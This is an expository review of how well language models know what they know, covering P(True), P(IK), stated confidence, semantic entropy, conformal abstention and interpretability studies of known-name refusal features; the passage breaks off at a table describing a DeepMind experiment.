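"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs and LAMBADA, which involves guessing the last word of a passage. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 worked examples it became reasonably calibrated, although the examples helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. Answers with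 a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

That advantage grew with model size, even though larger models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones.

Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped. For the question "Who was the third US president?", the prompt listed five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington) and then asked whether James Monroe was right. This improved the model's judgements a lot on short answers, but less on programs and worked maths solutions. Part of the gain probably came from seeing which answer recurred, since how often an answer recurs is itself a measure of uncertainty.

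### P(IK): judging the question before answering

*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Unlike P(True), it needed training. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, so the model learned to predict about 67% for that question.

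They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model on other kinds of task. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
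| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model's discrimination carried over but its calibration didn't. It separated the sums it could do from those it couldn't even better than it had with trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse because its confidence was at the wrong level. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and scored worse than if it had given 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The Brier scores for school maths make the model look better than it was, because it failed most of those problems and so a low probability was usually close to correct.

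P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without accompanying text.

To check whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only the first model could answer, its average P(IK) was 46% and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second could answer, the first model's average was 41% and the second's was 48%. P(IK) therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but not much.

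A high chance of success doesn't always mean knowledge, either. A model asked to name a composite number will be right about three times in four if it picks a number from 1 to 100 at random.

### Asking for a percentage in words

Both methods need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities. Most people have neither, but they can ask the model to write a percentage for how likely its answer is to be right. Companies have also become less willing to provide this access. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic has never given outside users Claude's token probabilities, Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations and only for the top five tokens.

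In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked early chatbots how likely their answers were to be right. Companies had trained these chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and tends to push a model's probabilities towards the extremes. The researchers couldn't see most of the chatbots' token probabilities, so they drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as an estimate of the model's probability. On trivia, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the sampled estimate. A version of P(True) did worse than either, at 0.164.

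Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped more. On science questions the calibration error was 0.256 for the sampled estimate, 0.234 for a single guess with a percentage, and 0.065 for the best of four guesses. Considering alternatives made ChatGPT less sure overall, but barely better at telling which answers were wrong. The three methods scored 0.752, 0.744 and 0.763 on a measure of the model's accuracy as it answers more of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about.

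Comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities have given mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the two about equally well calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence slightly better. By contrast, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on questions the models mostly got wrong, stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than token-probability confidence and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. Model size may explain some of the difference. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that token probabilities are much better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

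Token probabilities can be misleading when a model reasons before it answers. If it has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the next "C" will have a probability near 100%, which shows only that the model can copy its own conclusion. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) avoids this by stopping the reasoning 95% of the way through, asking for an answer at once, and reading the probabilities at that point.

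### The hard-easy effect and LifeEval

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running their main study, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, school science, logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, SAT reading questions, a set of true and false answers to judge, and a new test called LifeEval. They asked the models for a probability with each answer, or for every option if the question was multiple choice.

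On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B stated 89% confidence and got 34% right. On the reading questions, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% and got 98% right. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

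Models tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, probably because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. A model that stated 75% for everything would be overconfident on any test where it scored 50% and underconfident on any test where it scored 95%. It is therefore hard to study the effect by sorting questions by how many the models got right, because the sorting itself helps produce the pattern. Comparing different tests is also unreliable, because they differ in much more than difficulty.

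LifeEval avoids both problems. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which they will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the right probability for any guess. For a guess $k$, a margin of $r$ years, a starting age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

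where $S_i$ is the chance that someone alive at age $a$ reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Widening the margin makes the question easier without changing anything else about it.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

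The models guessed the age of death nearly as well as possible. On average, the best possible guesses would fall within the margin 56.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 52.8% for the six ordinary chat models. The two groups differed mainly in how well they estimated their chances of being right, with a calibration error of 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case. Its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point as the questions got harder.

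Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this in the written reasoning, and found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 72% of DeepSeek-R1's. The hard-easy effect remained when they kept only the responses with no such evidence. Memorisation can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage either, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of it and still had a calibration error of only 0.040.

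The study is weaker in how it handled awkward responses. The researchers dropped 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because their plan had no score for them, though a study of confidence should have had one. They also kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### Tests of newer models

The newest models in that study, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, came out in 2025. Later models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and one human volunteer scored 0.105.

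The near-tie in Brier scores partly reflects Gemini's higher accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. Gemini got 82.7% of its answers right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's stated confidence therefore contributed more to the score than Gemini's did.

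How closely the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched its accuracy varied widely by task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models had to spot AI-made portraits, and its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave it 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. It stated about 98% confidence and got 83% right, though the real gap is probably smaller because the grading software rejected some correct answers over their format. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same test. On a third task, in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable relation to whether it was right, and Claude Fable 5's had only a weak one.

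The largest gap between forecasts and results came from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13, including those that other people had already settled. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved 9.

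The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714, although that figure is based on only nine successes. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Letting it choose the problems probably widened the gap between its forecasts and its results, because a list of problems with high estimates will include many whose chances the model overestimated.

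Models seem quite generally to be overconfident when they predict success before an attempt, as in P(IK). *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through a long task. Most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but newer models were generally no better at this than older ones, except within the Claude family. *Blind Spots* (2026) also found every model overconfident about command-line tasks it had not yet tried. The overconfidence was 2 to 3 points greater on the harder of two benchmarks, which is a small hard-easy effect.

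Models have not become reliably calibrated at judging answers either. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol estimate the probability that other models' responses contained errors. GPT-6 Sol was more overconfident than cheap specialised models that return only a verdict and a probability.

Falling calibration errors on very hard tests can also mislead. When Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard opened, models got under 10% right, with calibration errors above 80%. The most accurate model now gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39%. But a model with that accuracy would have an error of only about 45% if it always claimed to be certain, so most of the improvement comes from being right more often. The second-placed model gets 46.5% right with an error of 20%, which does show better judgement.

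### Correcting confidence on held-out questions

If a model is too sure by a predictable amount, its developers or users can correct the number without retraining it. They ask it a set of questions with known answers, kept separate from the ones they care about, and fit a formula that turns its confidence into something closer to its accuracy. The usual formula is *temperature scaling*. For a single probability $p$, it is

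$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Researchers choose the temperature $T$ that makes the corrected probabilities fit the held-out answers best, then apply it to new questions. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, 99% becomes 86%, 95% becomes 76% and 60% becomes 54%.

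The answer that had 99% still comes before the one that had 95%, so the AUROC doesn't change at all. (When the formula rescales a whole set of options, the order of questions can shift slightly, but the correction still adds no information about which answers are wrong.)

The forecasts for the conjectures, for example, had a Brier score of 0.351. Giving every conjecture the overall success rate of 10.3% would score 0.093, but would not help anyone choose which ones to try. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its ten-point band keeps most of the ranking and scores 0.083, though this score is optimistic because the rates come from the same 87 problems. Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the overall level of the forecasts, and the model's ability to rank the problems adds only 0.01.

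Temperature scaling also can't change a confidence of exactly 100%, because the formula maps 1 to 1. This may be why it barely helped the version of P(True) that Tian and colleagues estimated from repeated samples: calibration error on science questions fell only from 0.312 to 0.309. For a model that reports 100% after nearly every answer, the best correction is to replace 100% with the model's overall accuracy, but its confidence is then no more useful than that of the model that always wrote "65%".

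A correction also works only while new questions resemble the held-out ones. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 99% confidence on the true-or-false trivia and got 85% right. On the logic puzzles, it stated 98% and got 97% right. A correction fitted to the trivia would make its stated confidence on the puzzles far too low.

Changing the prompt can do more than rescaling a model's stated confidence, because the model then produces new numbers. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, adding a warning about overconfidence to the prompt lowered the calibration error of all ten models tested and spread their stated confidence over a wider range. A wider range helps separate right answers from wrong ones only if the model gives the lower numbers to the wrong answers.

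## Detecting guesses by comparing repeated answers

Besides looking at the confidence a model states, we can look for uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answer changes. Software usually draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that divides its probability among several answers will give different ones on different runs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at Oxford (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, to the same prompt.

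### From repeated answers to a score

The method first samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, at a normal level of randomness. It also samples one answer with very little randomness, which is the answer to be checked.

It then groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge whether one answer implied another.

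The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k} P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x)$$

Here $P(C_k \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls in group $C_k$. The software estimates it by adding up the token probabilities of the answers in each group and rescaling the totals so that they sum to 1. If a company doesn't release token probabilities, the share of samples in each group works about as well as an estimate.

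Take the question about when a village station closed. Suppose five of the ten answers mean 1964, three mean 1965 and two mean 1963. The entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean 1964, the entropy is zero.

Entropy over wordings would not distinguish these two cases. If the model phrases all ten answers differently ("It closed in 1964", "The station shut in 1964"), each string forms its own group and the entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, whether or not the answers agree on the year.

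Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the other way round, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the reference passages that accompany some of these sets, because the models made too few errors when given them. GPT-4 marked the answers.

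They compared semantic entropy with three other scores: entropy over wordings, P(True), and a classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The table gives each score's average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
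| Classifier trained on activations | 0.687 |

Unlike the classifier, semantic entropy needs no examples of right and wrong answers. The classifier also performed worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller on larger models.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model asked to rewrite a biography may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropy across the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

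### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues call errors that change from one sample to the next *confabulations*. The term is confusing because Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite, errors that persist through every rewording of the question. The terms *varying errors* and *consistent errors* are clearer.

Semantic entropy can detect errors only when they vary from one answer to the next. If a model has wrongly learned from its training text that the station closed in 1966, it will answer 1966 all ten times and the entropy will be zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. When the paper came out, Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

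Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. In their tests on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors.

That failure was almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. This selection also explains the scores below 0.5, because some right answers vary a little and so look less certain than the errors. Two of their other findings are more informative. As models got larger, varying errors became much rarer, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Methods that don't rely on repeated answers, including P(True) and classifiers trained on activations, also did worse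 on consistent errors.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues inferred from their results that errors that vary between repeated answers were a main type of model error. This was reasonable for the models they tested, but if the trend found by Tan and colleagues continues, repeated sampling will detect a shrinking share of errors.

Training a model to be a chatbot may add to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after this training, on 22,267 factual questions. Errors with an average token probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

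The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 from 2024, because Farquhar and colleagues also tested chat models. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues resampled only answers the model was nearly certain of, which leaves out most guesses. Even so, the errors among those answers are the ones a confidence threshold misses, and more random sampling didn't expose them. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 reduced the share of these errors that persisted in Mistral-7B's chat version from 68% to 44%. But the AUROC of agreement between samples rose only from 0.535 to 0.548, so right answers must have become less stable too.

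A second model can help detect consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and trained a classifier on its activations as well. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar benefit from the text alone, by measuring how much different models disagree. It warns that models with similar training data may make the same errors.

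### Tests on newer models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested semantic entropy on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026) in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). The method's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across seven sets of questions, so it was often no better than chance (0.5). Across the models they tested, 39% to 99% of the wrongly answered questions, depending on the set, had all their sampled answers in a single group when sorted by meaning.

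Part of this failure comes from how the answers were grouped, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that newer models mostly make consistent errors. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an *embedding*) and grouped answers with similar enough embeddings, instead of testing whether the answers implied each other. Changing one digit in a date or an amount barely changes an embedding. On handwritten cheques, this version of semantic entropy scored 0.500, while a measure that used the degree of similarity between the same samples, without grouping them, scored 0.774. GPT-5.4's readings of the cheques therefore did vary, but the grouping treated different readings as the same.

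Variation can also be harmless when a question has several right answers. One question in these tests asked how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The number depends on the jurisdiction, and semantic entropy would flag a model that gave a different correct number each time.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer and may consider and reject several answers within one sample, so a second sample might add little. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three mid-sized open models on 17 sets of questions. Most were multiple-choice, so they didn't need to group answers by meaning and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They compared this share with the model's average stated confidence, and with the average of the two measures.

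| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence with two samples worked better than using either measure alone with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so many questions tie, and stated confidence probably helps most by breaking those ties. Agreement was generally weak, but there were exceptions, such as law questions, where it scored 0.668 with eight samples, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence.

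For a reasoning model, a sensible default is to ask the same question twice and also ask for its confidence as a percentage. But the models tested were open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### The cost of extra samples

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and sorting them adds more. If all ten agree, the software makes 9 comparisons, each with a test in both directions. If all ten differ in meaning, it makes 45. Yarin Gal, the 2024 paper's senior author, told the University of Oxford that this was "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is reasonable for a medical question with a one-sentence answer, but less convincing for reasoning models, whose samples can be much longer. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each.

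Researchers have since looked for versions that need less computing. In 2024, members of the same Oxford group introduced *semantic entropy probes*, small classifiers that estimate the entropy from the model's activations in a single run. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), this avoids a five- to tenfold increase in computing. Because the probes estimate semantic entropy, even a perfect one would miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

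*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still samples repeated answers but groups them by embedding, so it does not need to test whether one answer implies another. It may have the same trouble with single digits as the version Pawar and colleagues used.

*Kernel language entropy* refines the original method and takes about as much computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it replaces the groups with a network, in which the link between two answers is scored by whether each implies the other. "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse, so their link would score one out of two and they would count as partly in agreement.

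A high score can also trigger a second opinion, so that only doubtful questions cost more. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters chose option D with a token probability above 99.9%. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. The high entropy sent the question to a model six times as large, which correctly answered B. (The five samples must have come from looser settings than the first answer, because an option with that probability would otherwise have come up nearly every time.)

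### A threshold with a guarantee

To act on any of these scores, a system needs a threshold above which it declines to answer. An operator who picks a threshold of, say, 0.5 nats can't tell from that number how many questions the system will answer or how many of those answers will be right. *Conformal abstention* uses a sample of questions with known answers to set a threshold that puts bounds on both numbers.

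*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets an uncertainty threshold so that the system answers a chosen share of questions, $1-\alpha$. The model first answers $n$ calibration questions and gets an uncertainty score for each. With the scores ranked from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. For 999 calibration questions and a target of 50%, it is the 500th lowest score. A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the system answers if it takes one of the first 500, so the chance of an answer is 50%. In general, the chance lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

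The bound on accuracy follows from Bayes' rule. If the model got $c$ of the calibration questions right, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\geq\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \times \frac{c}{n}$$

where $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the chance that a right answer gets past the threshold. Suppose the model got 599 of the 999 questions right, and 450 of those were among the 500 with the lowest scores. Then $1-\beta$ is 450/600, or 0.75, and the bound is about 89.8%. Simple counting gives nearly the same figure, since 450 of the 500 answered questions were right.

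If the score had been useless, only about 300 of the 500 answers would have been right, and the bound would have been just under the model's ordinary accuracy of 60%. The guarantee holds for any score, but the guaranteed accuracy is high only when the score separates right answers from wrong ones well.

Both bounds assume *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. This is plausible if all the questions are drawn at random from the same stream. The assumption fails when users start asking about something new, which is when a warning would be most useful. The bounds also apply only to the average over questions, so a system could meet them while doing badly on one subject.

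The bound on accuracy has a smaller gap. The bound treats the model's observed accuracy, $c/n$, as its true accuracy, which exchangeability justifies only on average over many calibration sets. With 999 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the observed figure is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Yadkori and colleagues (2024), that limits the probability that a system both answers a question and gets it wrong. A system that answers only one question in twenty could get every answer wrong and still keep this probability below 10%. The newer guarantee is therefore more useful to someone who has received an answer.

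Xu and colleagues propose a score, the "geometry" in the title, that measures how the model's activations change as it answers. It captures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the activations, how much those layers change their direction, and how similar the resulting activations are to those behind earlier correct answers. A classifier trained on graded answers combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

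On six sets of questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, compared with 0.44 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. When the system answered instead of abstaining, it was right 75.0% of the time on average, the best result of the methods compared, though the method does not guarantee that accuracy.

The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on the three models tested, and the geometric score between 0.80 and 0.88. Misconceptions can lead a model to give the same wrong answer each time, so comparing repeated answers should fail on these questions.

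The comparison somewhat favours the geometric score, because Xu and colleagues used 80% of each set of questions to build it, while semantic entropy needs no marked answers. They also applied a trained correction to the competing scores, which often made those scores worse. A fairer test would have trained the geometric score on one set of questions and tested it on another. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on activations lost accuracy in that kind of test, and the conformal guarantee would no longer apply.

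## The internal signals that decide between answering and declining

To learn why a model answers one question and declines another, researchers have to examine its computation before the first word of the reply. Stated confidence and repeated sampling help an outsider decide whether to trust an answer, but they don't explain the model's choice to give one.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They also gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as a sentence to complete, without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, and it wrote "Pickleball".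 The model had the same information about Batkin with and without that formatting, so something about the chat setting must have made it decline.

### How researchers find features and test them

Single activations are hard to interpret, because each neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns across many activations that tend to appear with one recognisable concept. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, then

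$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, $a_j(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. For any one piece of text, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

The second network learns its features without being given their meanings, so researchers label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, with 30 million features, in place of the model's neurons. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and they drew the result as an *attribution graph*. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

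The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by turning some features up or down in Claude itself and seeing what it writes. Turning feature $j$ up means adding a multiple of its pattern, $\alpha d_j$, to the activations, a technique called *steering*. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up, Claude answered "Sacramento". Steering gives evidence that the model uses a piece of information, whereas a probe can only show that the activations contain it.

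The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. It also copies the model's attention, the step that moves information between words, without explaining it.

### The known-name mechanism

In a chat, Claude seems to decline by default. Features active in almost any conversation with a user directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant says it has too little information. Features for unfamiliar names further activate this group, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

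A familiar name turns off Claude's default of declining to answer. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features about him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude names the sport. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the "known entity" or "known answer" features, so Claude declines, even though the word "sport" in the question still pushes it towards naming one.

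Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by experiment. When they turned up the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude named apparently random sports, including chess. Turning the same features down for the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

In another test, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features failed to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although the account suggests it should. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. The features they found can change Claude's decision, but other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

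The same mechanism can explain an error. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about their co-author Josh Batson, who is less well known, Claude declined. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline the question about Karpathy too.

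Claude recognised Karpathy's name and knew his field, but that wasn't enough to name one of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues think the model may be guessing that it will know the answer because the name is familiar. That guess works well for the kinds of facts a model usually knows about people it recognises, but badly for minor facts about famous people. One error in one model doesn't show how many hallucinations arise this way.

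### Known and unknown names in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

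They then scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known and unknown names. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They calculated this score separately for the four kinds of name and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across them, which ruled out features that worked only for obscure films, for example. The best "unknown" feature in the smallest model was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called *20 Angry Men*.

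Turning this feature up made the chat version of that model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The steering was very strong, around twice the overall size of the activations, and could have disrupted much else. In a more convincing test without steering, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" pattern, and refusals fell sharply. Steering had weaker effects in the two larger models.

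These features were already present in Gemma before chat training, and they also influenced refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new action, declining. That would also explain why Claude guessed "Pickleball" outside the chat format.

The signal had much less influence on what the model reported. When the researchers asked the smallest Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering changed this answer only slightly.

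Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that could predict whether a chat model's answer would be wrong when it did not decline the question. The best one they found in an older Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". A feature that predicts wrong answers is closer to what a user needs than a signal about names, because a model can know a name without knowing the answer. Their main experiment provides little evidence about such cases because it discarded the partly known names.

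### Confidence as a cause of declining

A model may decline for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to test whether a model acts on its confidence in an answer.

| Phase | What the model could do | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | Its confidence before it had any way to decline |
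| 2 | Choose an answer, or option 5 to decline | Whether the earlier confidence predicts which questions it declines |
| 3 | The same, while the researchers steer its activations | Whether changing confidence changes how often it declines |
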